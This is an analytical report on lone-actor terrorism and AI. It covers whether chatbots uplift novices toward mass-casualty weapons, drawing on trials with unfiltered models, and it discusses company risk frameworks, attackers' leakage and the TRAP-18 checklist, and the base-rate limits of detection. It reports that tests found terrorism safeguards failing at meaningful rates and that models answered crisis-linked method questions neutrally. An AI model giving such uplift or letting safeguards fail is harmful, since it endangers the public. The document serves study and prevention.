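Lone actors have very rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and the samples in the case studies are too small for estimating the rate. If 1 in 100 lone actors seriously sought such a weapon, a sample of 119, the size of Gill's, would include about one of them on average and none 30 percent of the time.

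In the European database of lone attacks, firearms and explosives caused all but about a dozen of the 195 deaths. Knives, vehicles and all other methods caused the rest.

Attempts are harder to count, partly because the total depends on how an attempt is defined. American prosecutors have used biological weapons laws against people who mailed ricin, a plant toxin, to politicians, but those letters mainly endangered whoever opened them. Including such cases makes lone actors look much more interested in mass killing than they are.

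According to *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, terrorists have carried out only a handful of attacks with weapons of mass destruction in recent decades, none of them nuclear or radiological. Its two examples are the 2001 anthrax letters and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

The anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that one man had sent them, a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he acted alone but was an expert whose job gave him the skill, the material and a reason to be in the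 laboratory at night. The sender may not have wanted to kill many people, because some of the letters named the disease or told the reader to take an antibiotic.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, clearly wanted mass casualties. It had money, its own premises and, as CSIS notes, numerous scientists and engineers. Yet its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. It had more success with nerve gas, but its subway attack killed fewer than 20 people, while the lone gunman on the island of Utøya killed 69.

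A third case, in Oregon in 1984, fits the same pattern. Members of a religious commune with its own medical laboratory deliberately gave about 750 people food poisoning, and nobody died.

In all three cases, people with scientific or medical training had access to a laboratory for long enough to fail and try again. Two of the cases involved groups, and none resembled a person working at home from a textbook. Even with these advantages, the attackers killed few people by the standards of the frameworks. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

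Like the case studies, this record predates chatbots. Aum's history suggests that general scientific education was not enough, but its members may have lacked the specialist advice that a good model could now give. OpenAI cites successful troubleshooting as an example of meaningful help for a novice. But CSIS lists practical skill, laboratory equipment, materials, safety procedures and unpredictable conditions as major remaining constraints, and advice removes few of these.

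### When the wish and the ability meet

The main argument for planning around novices is that few people have both the wish to kill very many people and the ability to do it. The Maryland scientist, if he was guilty, had the ability but may not have wanted to kill on that scale, while Aum wanted to but was only partly capable of it. AI could increase the number of people with both by giving the ability to those who already have the wish.

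Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to kill on this scale, and that 1 in 10,000 of them is able to. The expected number of people with both is then

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.1$$

and the chance that even one such person exists is a little under 10 percent. If AI raises the able share to 1 in 100, the expected number is 10, and it is almost certain that there is at least one. Nobody has to become more hostile for this to happen. The numbers are invented, but they show how a danger could grow a hundredfold without any change in the number of people who wish for it.

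People with this wish may be especially unlikely to have the skills to act on it, plausibly because learning to handle dangerous biological material normally takes years of study and supervised work. During that time, someone in a severe personal crisis may drop out, someone who stays gets an income, colleagues and a future to lose, and supervisors have time to notice that something is wrong. If a person could use a model to skip the training, he would also skip these checks.

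The argument depends heavily on what makes people unable to carry out a mass-casualty attack. The next table splits ability into knowledge, which a model can supply, and everything else, such as materials, equipment and practised skill. It assumes that the two are independent and that the model gives everyone all the knowledge they need.

| | Have the knowledge | Have everything else | Able | Expected among 1,000 |
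|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is scarce, without AI | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge is scarce, with AI | All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Knowledge is common, without AI | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge is common, with AI | All | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |

Both versions have the same starting point, but AI multiplies the danger by 100 in one and by 2 in the other. The rarity of past attacks is consistent with both, so it isn't enough to determine how worried to be.

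If the number of able people rose a hundredfold, attacks would probably rise by much less. Someone who gained the ability from a chatbot hasn't shown the persistence of someone who spent years acquiring it. If half of the people who were already able would complete the project, but only 1 in 20 of the newly able would, the expected number of completed projects would rise about elevenfold, from 0.05 to about 0.55, which is still a very large increase for an attack that could kill thousands.

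The number of people who want to use a mass-casualty weapon also matters, and it may be small. Most lone attackers blame someone in particular, and a man with a grudge against his employer has no obvious use for a weapon that kills strangers indiscriminately. CSIS argues that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, partly because they don't want to harm their supporters. It is more worried about cults and nihilistic violent extremists, who have no supporters to protect.

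Those extremists are the lone actors most relevant to the frameworks. However, many of them also want notoriety, which a shooting brings within hours. The boy who attacked the school in Pirkkala wanted to do something "significant", and he used a knife. Someone who wants an audience may not be willing to spend a year on a project that nobody can see and that will probably fail.

### What happens when novices try

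Researchers can test part of this argument by giving novices harmless tasks that call for similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most realistic trial so far. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled a longer biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They told participants what to achieve but not how. To prevent participants from getting human help, the researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post. The models ran without the automated filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

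Access to models made no clear difference to how many people completed the whole procedure. In the group with models, 5.2 percent did so, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without, or about four people against five. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, models raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

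That interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial doesn't show that models are useless to novices. Small gains on each task could also compound. If success rose by a factor of 1.4 on each of five independent tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The trial found no sign of such compounding, but with only nine people finishing in total, it could easily have missed a substantial effect.

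The results were very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with access to several leading models to novices with only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems, from short questions to long, multi-step tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate overall and did better on seven of the eight sets. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

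Together, the trials fit Kenney's distinction between written instructions and practised skill. They weakly favour the version of the overlap argument in which knowledge is not the main obstacle. The support is weak because the trials tested models from 2025, and later models are much more capable. A better model might detect a novice's mistakes from a photograph or a vague description, which would help with some of what novices now have to learn by practice.

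In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. An agent that does the computer work itself would remove that limit, though it would not help at the laboratory bench. The novices with models were also more confident than those without on every task. That confidence is partly justified where a model has improved their answers, but it may carry over to laboratory work, where it isn't justified, and encourage lone actors to make attempts they otherwise wouldn't.

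Neither trial provides much evidence about the kind of person the frameworks are concerned with. The laboratory study provided premises and materials, which a lone actor would have to find without alarming a supplier. Participants also didn't have to hide their work from a landlord or a relative. These conditions made success easier than it would be in reality. Other conditions made it harder, because a determined person might continue for years instead of eight weeks and could look for human help that the trial blocked.

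The largest difference between study participants and real attackers is motive. Participants had agreed to do harmless tasks, so their persistence is weak evidence of whether someone planning a mass killing would keep going through months of failure. An attacker might be more driven than a volunteer, or too unstable to keep to any routine. Testing novices can narrow the estimated share of people who are able to carry out such an attack, but estimates of how many people want to, and how long they would persist, have to come from research on real attackers, which includes almost no cases of this kind.

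Because the models in the laboratory trial had no safety filters, the trial measured how much they could help a novice, rather than how much help a customer could get from the public versions. The result applies more to someone who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

### Whether this focus neglects ordinary attacks

Some terrorism specialists think the companies have their priorities wrong. Breaking Defense argues that guns and conventional explosives already kill thousands of people every year, so AI is most likely to cause deaths by making ordinary attacks more effective. It says the companies have devoted hiring, grants and risk reports to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but have done little about conventional ones. It recommends that they give the two similar priority and hire terrorism experts. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) makes a related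 criticism of governance, that none of the three companies' frameworks treats terrorism as a distinct risk area. OpenAI's does mention terrorists as possible users of biological and chemical weapons.

The companies restrict help with ordinary violence, but mostly outside these frameworks. Heath acknowledges that all three ban terrorist use in their usage policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported testing recent models on extremism. But he argues that these measures lack the thresholds and formal preparation that the frameworks require for biological weapons. External testing has also been limited. Heath describes two academic exercises, one with 2,250 requests and one with 3,840, and neither was repeated regularly. Both found that safeguards against terrorist requests failed at meaningful rates.

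The companies mainly reply that severity justifies the emphasis. OpenAI says it sets a high bar to give the worst risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards cover lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". CSIS doubts that AI will transform terrorism but agrees that a small chance of catastrophe justifies sustained vigilance.

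The disagreement depends on how much AI raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack, as a rough calculation shows. Lone attacks in the European database killed 13 people a year. If AI assistance made such attacks 10 percent deadlier, it would cause 1.3 extra deaths a year. If AI also added a small yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected harm from the two would be equal when that chance was about 1 in 77,000. A chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10 expected deaths a year from the biological attack, and a chance of 1 in a million would mean 0.1.

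Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold. Critics could also reasonably start from deaths in all terrorist attacks worldwide. If those came to 5,000 a year, a 10 percent increase would be 500 deaths, and the biological attack would need a yearly chance of 1 in 200 to match that in expected deaths. But organised groups cause most of those deaths, so this version of the criticism has little to do with lone actors.

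Expected deaths are also a poor guide to what a company should work on next, because the value of the work depends on what it can prevent. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a company can block it with little inconvenience to legitimate users. Huge numbers of people ask about firearms, vehicles or public events for ordinary reasons. Refusing to answer would inconvenience them and stop few attackers, since simple attacks need so little technical advice.

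For this reason, the critics' case for stronger filters on conventional weapons is better for explosives than for shootings. Breaking Defense supports their case by comparing pairs of attacks, such as the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, and the Islamic State's Paris attacks, which killed 130. It attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Paris attackers were an organised team backed by an armed group, and a lone actor with a chatbot would still lack a team. The article also calls incompetence a major cause of failed attacks, but in the American data, far more plots failed because they were discovered than because the plotters made mistakes.

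The critics have a stronger case when they say that the companies have no equivalent process for ordinary attacks. Protecting against a lone gunman depends less on which technical questions a model refuses than on how it responds to a user who voices grievances for months, and on whether anyone at the company notices. Biosecurity specialists are not trained to judge such conversations, and a filter for dangerous biology will not detect them.

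OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. The shooting on Utøya would have met this threshold, but the framework covers only hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. A mass shooting would therefore fall outside its categories however many people it killed. OpenAI could assess the deadliest conventional attacks by adding a category for them, without lowering its threshold for severity.

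## Warning signs before an attack

Tips from community members led American police to about a third of the mass-casualty plots they foiled. A tip is possible only if a plotter shows some sign of what he intends and someone else notices it and takes it seriously enough to report it. Threat assessors have spent decades classifying these signs. Chatbots complicate their work because a person may now confide in one instead of a friend.

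### Leakage and the other warning behaviours

In a 2000 study of school violence, Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI introduced the term "leakage" for any clue to a student's feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal an attack, including poems, drawings and tattoos. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, narrowed it to communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. A person can leak on purpose or by accident, and can name a time and place or only hint. The definition covers conversations, letters, diaries, videos and any future media, as long as someone could have discovered the communication before the attack.

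One scheme lists eight warning behaviours, including leakage. Warning behaviours are things a person does as an attack approaches, unlike fixed risk factors such as age.

| Warning behaviour | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or starting an attack |
| Fixation | A growing and unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, a servant of a cause or a successor to earlier attackers |
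| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, often to test whether one can do it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm |
| Last resort | Desperation, and a belief that only violence is left and that it can't wait |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

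Meloy and O'Toole consider a direct threat the least important of the eight warning signs for these attacks. In two studies covering 58 people who attacked public figures, none had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand. In another study, however, most of the 34 adolescent mass murderers had threatened their victims. A threat is also a more important sign when the person making it is close to the target, such as a former partner.

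### How an assessor uses the TRAP-18

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist that combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, explain how it works. (Meloy developed the tool and earns income from its manual and from training people to use it.)

Three of the longer-term characteristics concern a person's beliefs: a grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, and thinking that has become rigid and contemptuous. Four concern setbacks and isolation: a thwarted career, failure to join a group, dependence on an online community, and never having had a lasting intimate relationship. The remaining three are mental disorder, inventive tactical thinking, and a history of criminal violence.

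The assessor marks each of the 18 indicators as present or absent if there is enough evidence. There is no total score at which a person is judged dangerous. If only longer-term characteristics are present, the assessor would normally keep the case under review, which Guldimann and Meloy compare to a storm watch. If even one warning behaviour is present, the watch becomes a warning, and the assessor's team would interview the person or his family, check records, and draw up safety plans for places he might attack.

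For example, suppose a man has lost his career, blames a government agency and spends his nights on an extremist forum. On those facts alone, assessors would monitor him. If he then told a colleague that he was going to shoot people at the agency, that would be leakage, and they would step in. Guldimann and Meloy think that a grievance, an ideology and hardened thinking together probably justify active management, even without a known warning behaviour.

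The rule that one warning behaviour is enough is a hypothesis that researchers did not derive from data. The checklist also leaves out protective factors, which make violence less likely. Its main benefit is to make assessors look for signs they might otherwise overlook. Amman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which structured tools outperformed unaided professional judgement, but that is much easier than picking out future attackers from the general population.

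### How often attackers give themselves away

Schuurman and colleagues recorded several kinds of disclosure among their 55 lone actors. The last column again counts every case with missing information as a "yes".

| Finding in the 55 cases | Confirmed | No information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told others of their radical or extremist convictions | 86% | 7% | 93% |
| Gave others the idea that they were up to something suspicious and possibly violent | 58% | 7% | 65% |
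| Had contact with the authorities while planning or preparing | 49% | 7% | 56% |
| Spoke of wanting to commit an unspecified attack | About 33% | 11% | About 44% |
| Authorities already suspected them of terrorism | 27% | 11% | 38% |
| Disclosed specific intentions | 26% | 7% | 33% |

The 86 percent figure covers statements of belief, which Meloy and O'Toole would not count as leakage. Only the two rows about a wish or plan to attack clearly meet their definition. If nobody belongs in both rows, about 59 percent of the attackers leaked. In Gill, Horgan and Deckert's larger study, family or friends knew of the person's specific intent in a similar share of cases, 64 percent, but the two samples overlap heavily.

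Of the 14 people who disclosed specific intentions, about ten (71 percent) did so offline. The sample is small, and because the cases are old, the balance has probably shifted since then. People who spoke of an unspecified attack did so online as often as offline.

Rates for other kinds of attackers depend on the definition too. In a US Secret Service study of 37 school attacks, at least one other person knew of the attacker's thinking or plans in 81 percent of cases. A study of the 15 deadliest mass shootings between 1998 and 2018 reported 87 percent, but it counted violent thoughts as well as intentions. None of the studies that Meloy and O'Toole reviewed had a comparison group.

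### The usual order of signs

On average, the 55 lone actors first voiced their convictions and later an intention to use violence. Most kinds of preparation came after that. Of these steps, choosing a target came closest to the attack. Leakage typically began years before the attack, and threats to the target came about five months before. A few signs, such as writing a will or recording a farewell video, tended to appear close to the attack.

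Schuurman and colleagues describe these timings as suggestive, because many dates were missing or approximate. When a source gave only a range, they used the earliest likely date, which makes the warning period look longer. With so few cases, a few people with very long histories could also raise the average. The order is therefore more reliable than the number of months, though an individual attacker may not follow it.

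The earliest signs are also the least specific. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed 119,473 social media posts, comparing those of 26 right-wing extremists who later committed an offence with those of 48 who held similar views but did not. Hateful or ideological content did not distinguish the two groups, but those who later offended talked more about violent action, planning and logistics. The study was exploratory and wasn't limited to lone actors, but it suggests that a company should pay more attention when a user moves from complaining about an enemy to working out practical details than when he only becomes more hateful.

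### Whether leakage is a cry for help

The motive for leakage affects how others should respond to it. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations, a cry for help and a search for fame. They studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each killing at least four people. Seventy-nine of the attackers (46.5 percent) had leaked, 35 by speaking specifically of a shooting and the rest by threatening violence in general terms.

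About two thirds of those who leaked did so in person. They most often told a colleague or boss (15 people) or a wife or girlfriend (14). Only three told a mental health professional and two told the police. Attackers at schools below college level were the most likely to leak (12 of 13).

Leakage was much more common among people who had been in counselling or had been suicidal:

| Group | Number of attackers | Share who leaked |
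|---|---|---|
| Earlier counselling | 49 | 73% |
| No known counselling | 121 | 36% |
| Suicidal before the attack | 53 | 66% |
| No known suicidality | 47 | 32% |

Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for age, location and other factors. The odds of leaking were seven times as high for people with earlier counselling (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 24.8) and 3.7 times as high for those who had been suicidal (1.0 to 13.6). The researchers found no such link with fame-seeking and concluded that leakage is best understood as a cry for help. They warn that expelling or prosecuting someone who leaks could deepen that person's crisis and discourage others from speaking.

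The evidence supports that reading only weakly. The researchers counted missing information about mental health as a "no". Thorough reporting on a case is more likely to reveal both counselling and leakage, which could create a correlation between them even if neither affected the other. Attackers who leaked also killed more people on average (8.5 compared with 6.1), and the deadliest shootings get the most coverage. The result on fame is weaker still, because only 12 attackers were known to seek fame, eight of whom leaked.

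Meloy and O'Toole argue that attackers who leak their intent generally don't want anyone to catch or stop them, and suggest other motives for leaking, such as excitement, a wish to frighten people, a need for attention, or anxiety about the attack. This is a judgement from case work, and it doesn't contradict the statistics, because someone may want relief from despair without wanting anyone to prevent the attack.

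The motives can also coexist. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026) describes a would-be attacker who wanted to set a record for the number of people killed. A hospital had previously admitted him for homicidal thoughts. He told someone he had met in hospital about a document describing his ideas. That person went to the police, who prevented the attack. CNA presents the case as an example of fame-seeking, but the man also had the kind of psychiatric history that Peterson and colleagues associate with a cry for help.

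### The attacker who told nobody

The man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018 gave almost no warning. Amman and colleagues found only one instance of leakage, a post on the social network Gab about a minute before he went in. He had posted there 627 times that year. Much of what he wrote was violently antisemitic, but he never stated an intention to attack until the last post.

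In hindsight, Amman and colleagues marked six of the eight warning behaviours and seven of the ten longer-term characteristics as present. They conclude that the case would have looked like a high or imminent risk if others had observed and reported what he was doing. But much of the evidence came too late to help. The leakage and most of the evidence of last resort come from his final post. Much of the energy burst happened that same morning, and the clearest evidence that he saw himself as a soldier comes from what he said in custody. He planned the attack in private. Fixation was therefore the only warning behaviour that strangers could readily have seen, and many others on the same network were posting similar material.

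His posting increased over the three months before the attack, then fell during the last week and stopped the day before. Schuurman and colleagues looked for a similar lull in their 55 cases, but found no evidence of one in 47 percent and had no usable information on the rest, so silence is not a dependable warning sign either.

Other secretive attackers have been just as deadly. In 1927, a man bombed a school in Bath, Michigan, killing 45 people. Meloy and O'Toole found no evidence that he had told anyone about his plan. Neighbours and colleagues had noticed his odd behaviour but explained it away. People this secretive may not confide in a chatbot either.

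### Whether telling a chatbot is leakage

Meloy and O'Toole's definition of leakage leaves it unclear whether telling a chatbot about a planned attack counts. The definition requires a third party, usually a person, but it also covers diaries that nobody else may have read. The most useful test is whether someone could have discovered the message in time. By that test, telling a commercial chatbot is leakage if the company could have found the conversation in time, even if nobody looked. Telling a model that runs on the user's own computer is more like writing in a diary at home.

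A long conversation with a chatbot can resemble a diary in other ways, although the chatbot replies. The man who assassinated a presidential candidate in Los Angeles in 1968 had written for months in his diary that the candidate must die, believing that writing it would make it happen. The man who attacked a Pittsburgh gym in 2009 kept an online log and wrote that it was helping him to justify his plan. Writing seems to have been part of how both men prepared themselves to kill.

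Some messages are like web searches in that they ask for information without giving a reason. *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, points out that many people in acute distress never say what is wrong and instead ask about methods of harm. The models often answered such questions neutrally and accurately with little attempt to assess the risk, even when they could identify the message as a sign of a crisis. A practical question doesn't state an intent, so it isn't leakage on its own. It may be pathway behaviour if the person is researching an attack, but someone could ask the same question out of curiosity or for work.

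A user may also confide in a chatbot. Mother Jones (2026) obtained the chat logs of the defendant in the Florida State shooting and found that he had been lonely and suicidal in the months beforehand and worried that he was an "incel". In the Tumbler Ridge case, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a counsellor and "trusted confidant", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, has asked whether a therapist's obligation to warn might be appropriate when someone uses a chatbot as a therapist. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot may have no way to contact anyone, and perhaps nobody at the company will ever read the conversation.

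The contents of a user's chat log matter more to a threat assessor than the label. A log can show fixation, if the user returns to the same subject for months, and identification, if the user admires earlier attackers. It is poor evidence of what happens offline. Meloy and O'Toole observed that different people see different signs, so a relative might notice a new weapon while a classmate hears a threat. A company sees only what the user types, and the user may be lying or writing fiction.

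### What friends no longer hear, and what the log records

Attackers could become harder to detect if they confide in chatbots instead of in friends, relatives or colleagues, but easier to detect if chatbots record the thoughts of people who would otherwise have told nobody. Both effects could occur at once, even in the same person. No known study has compared what attackers told chatbots with what they would otherwise have told people, so we have no direct evidence of how common either effect is among people planning violence.

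The closest evidence that chatbots replace human listeners comes from mental health care. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on psychiatric patients' use of language models, describes cases in which clinicians did not learn what a patient had shared with a chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of chatbot use. Neither source shows that these patients would otherwise have told a person. The man at Windsor Castle lied to almost everyone while telling his chatbot that he was an assassin, but he might have kept the secret from people even without a chatbot.

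Whether a chatbot replaces human listeners probably depends on why a person leaks his plans. Someone who leaks to relieve anxiety might get enough relief from a chatbot to stop talking to friends, but someone who wants to frighten people or become famous still needs a human audience. Isolated people are also less likely to have a listener whom a chatbot could replace. Guldimann and Meloy describe a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists in which those who carried out their attacks were less likely ever to have had a lasting intimate relationship than those whom police stopped. One possible reason is that a partner might have noticed the plan and disrupted it. If a person has no partner, a chat log may be the only record of what he was thinking.

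The Tumbler Ridge case shows that an AI company can have warning signs before an attack. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations for a disturbing fascination with extreme violence and suspended the account, but reportedly did not tell the police (Lior, 2026, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*). The attacker also signalled on social media a desire to harm herself and others, Mother Jones (2026) reports. Police documents on a school attack in rural Minnesota described many warning signs besides the attacker's use of ChatGPT (Riedman, *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack*).

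These cases can't show which effect is larger, because nobody knows whom the attackers would have told without a chatbot. *Assessing leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) compared foiled and completed mass shootings in which the attackers had leaked their intentions. Researchers could add chat logs to a study like this to check whether people who confided in a chatbot told fewer people, and whether police stopped them less often.

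Friends, relatives and professionals who hear a warning may also dismiss it or fail to report it. In 1966, a student in Austin, Texas, told a university psychiatrist that he fantasized about shooting people from a campus tower. The psychiatrist did not report it, and the student carried out the attack five months later. Before a 2008 attack at a college in Kauhajoki, Finland, the attacker's half-sister thought he was joking when he talked about shooting people at his school. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained listener the weak link, because people tend to explain away what they hear or assume that someone else will act.

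A hypothetical example shows how these effects might balance. Suppose that, without chatbots, 50 out of 100 people planning attacks would tell another person, and a fifth of those listeners would alert the police, producing 10 reports. Once chatbots are available, 15 of the 50 confide only in a chatbot, so reports from listeners fall to seven. But another 20 people, who would otherwise have told nobody, also confide in a chatbot. The chatbot company now has records of 35 people who have not told a friend or relative, and it would have to alert the police about three of them, or about 9 percent, to make up for the lost reports. If the 20 extra people had stayed silent, it would have to report three out of 15, or 20 percent, the same rate as human listeners.

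Even if telling a chatbot about a plan led to a police report as often as telling a friend, it might prevent fewer attacks, because a friend can also help without calling the police. He can visit, persuade the person to get help or ask the person's family to lock up a gun. And if the user runs the model on his own computer, a chance to intervene is lost every time he confides in the chatbot instead of a friend.

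## Why warning signs cannot pick out attackers on their own

A company that stores the conversations of a few people planning attacks also stores those of hundreds of millions of people who aren't planning any. To identify the attackers, it needs signs that are common among them and rare among everyone else. Most case studies have no comparison group, so they don't show a sign's base rate, or how common it is in the whole population.

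### Signs that attackers share with the public

For *The Base Rate Study*, a team that included Gill started from a codebook on 125 lone-actor terrorists, turned most of its items into survey questions, and put them to 2,108 people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The figures for sensitive items come from 706 of them, who answered those questions directly. (The team also tried an indirect method meant to make people more candid, but it produced impossible results, including an estimate that minus 40 percent of the public had interacted with extremists online.)

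The indicators that were more common among the terrorists included a criminal conviction (reported by 2.6 percent of the public), access to a stockpile of weapons (3.3 percent), and having expressed a desire to hurt others (12.8 percent). The team found no reliable difference in how many people had looked at material by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos (11.9 percent of the public), or at material about them (18.7 percent). Financial problems were more common among the public. The result for manifestos is a problem for anyone designing a monitoring system, because an interest in past attackers seems an obvious thing to look for.

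The public also reported more recent stresses overall, averaging 5.3 from the less sensitive part of the list, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. Some of this gap arises because survey respondents described their own lives, while the researchers relied on court papers and news reports for the terrorists. Journalists rarely mention stresses such as a broken promise. The comparison could also mislead because nearly 98 percent of the terrorists were men, compared with 45 percent of the survey sample. An indicator that is more common among men in general could therefore look like a sign of terrorism.

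Whether mental disorder appears more common among lone attackers can depend on the comparison. The survey team found that diagnosed disorders were more common among the terrorists than among the public, but Sarma and colleagues judged lone actors' rates to be broadly in line with the general population. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker, in *Personal Characteristics of Lone-Actor Terrorists*, reported a disorder in 35 percent of European perpetrators, compared with an estimated 27 percent of the public. Even if that gap is real, a person with a disorder is only about 1.3 times as likely as the average person to be an attacker.

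### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines the accuracy of a sign with the base rate of what it is supposed to detect. In words, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker equals the number of attackers flagged divided by the total number of people flagged. In symbols, with $A$ for "will attack" and $F$ for "flagged":

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(F \mid A)\,P(A) + P(F \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

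Suppose that a chatbot has 900 million users and that 90 of them will carry out an attack within a year. Suppose also that an automated detector flags 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else over that year. All four numbers are assumptions, and the error rates are generous to the detector. Then

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0000001}{0.9 \times 0.0000001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999999} \approx 0.00009$$

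The detector flags 81 of the 90 attackers, but it also flags about 900,000 people who would not have attacked, so only about one flagged person in 11,000 is an attacker. It still classifies 99.9 percent of users correctly. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a detector that never flagged anybody would be even more accurate, misclassifying only the 90 attackers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

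| Assumption changed | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Attackers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 900,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Detector catches every attacker | 90 | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten times as many attackers | 810 | 900,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 81 | 90,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Catching more attackers hardly changes the result, while cutting false alarms tenfold improves it about tenfold. But even wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of users is hard to achieve, because each user has many conversations in a year and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of conversations, each user had 100 conversations, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag nearly 10 percent of users, or about 86 million people.

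The rule also limits how useful a common sign can be. If 12.8 percent of the public have expressed a desire to hurt others, a person who has done so is at most about eight times as likely to attack as the average person, even if every attacker has done it. In this example, the sign would raise the chance from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1.3 million. A recent threat that names a place and a date is much rarer, so it can raise the chance far more.

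### Adding a second review

Suppose human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 80 percent of the true cases, but also mistakenly keep 0.1 percent of the others. That leaves about 65 attackers among 965 people, or roughly one in 15. This would be a remarkable result, although the two stages together would have missed 25 attackers.

It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, but they won't be. The detector has already cleared nearly everyone who is easy to clear. The 900,000 people it wrongly flagged will include crime writers, people who joke about killing their boss, and furious people who mean what they say but will never act. Many of them will also look dangerous to the reviewers, who are reading the same words. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 1 percent of these people instead of 0.1 percent, about 9,000 would remain, and one in 140 of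 the people still flagged would be an attacker. At 5 percent, it would be about one in 700.

The dependence may help with true cases, because the attackers the detector caught are probably the most explicit ones, and reviewers might keep more than 80 percent of them. But this could add at most 16 attackers to the 65, too few to offset thousands of extra false positives.

A second review helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, reviewers who could find out whether a person had recently bought a gun would make different mistakes from a system that reads messages. An AI company seldom has that kind of information.

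### How well the TRAP-18 separates cases

The TRAP-18, a checklist of warning behaviours and longer-term characteristics used by threat assessors, does better than chance at separating violent extremists from non-violent ones. Guldimann and Meloy describe an independent study of 58 American "sovereign citizens", mostly right-wing extremists who oppose the government. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 only non-violent crimes. Classifying them by the number of indicators present was correct for 44 of the 58 (75.9 percent), compared with 52 percent if all of them had been classified as violent.

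A second study compared 33 North American terrorist attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but whom professionals had managed successfully. Nine of the 18 indicators differed significantly between the two groups. But Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, point out that two of these nine, one of them a direct threat, were more common among the people who had not attacked. In a follow-up study of the same 56 people by two of the original researchers, the total number of indicators had a correlation of only 0.21 with being an attacker, and the confidence interval included zero. Statistics also cannot correct for the fact that nobody knows how many of the 23 would have attacked if professionals had left them alone.

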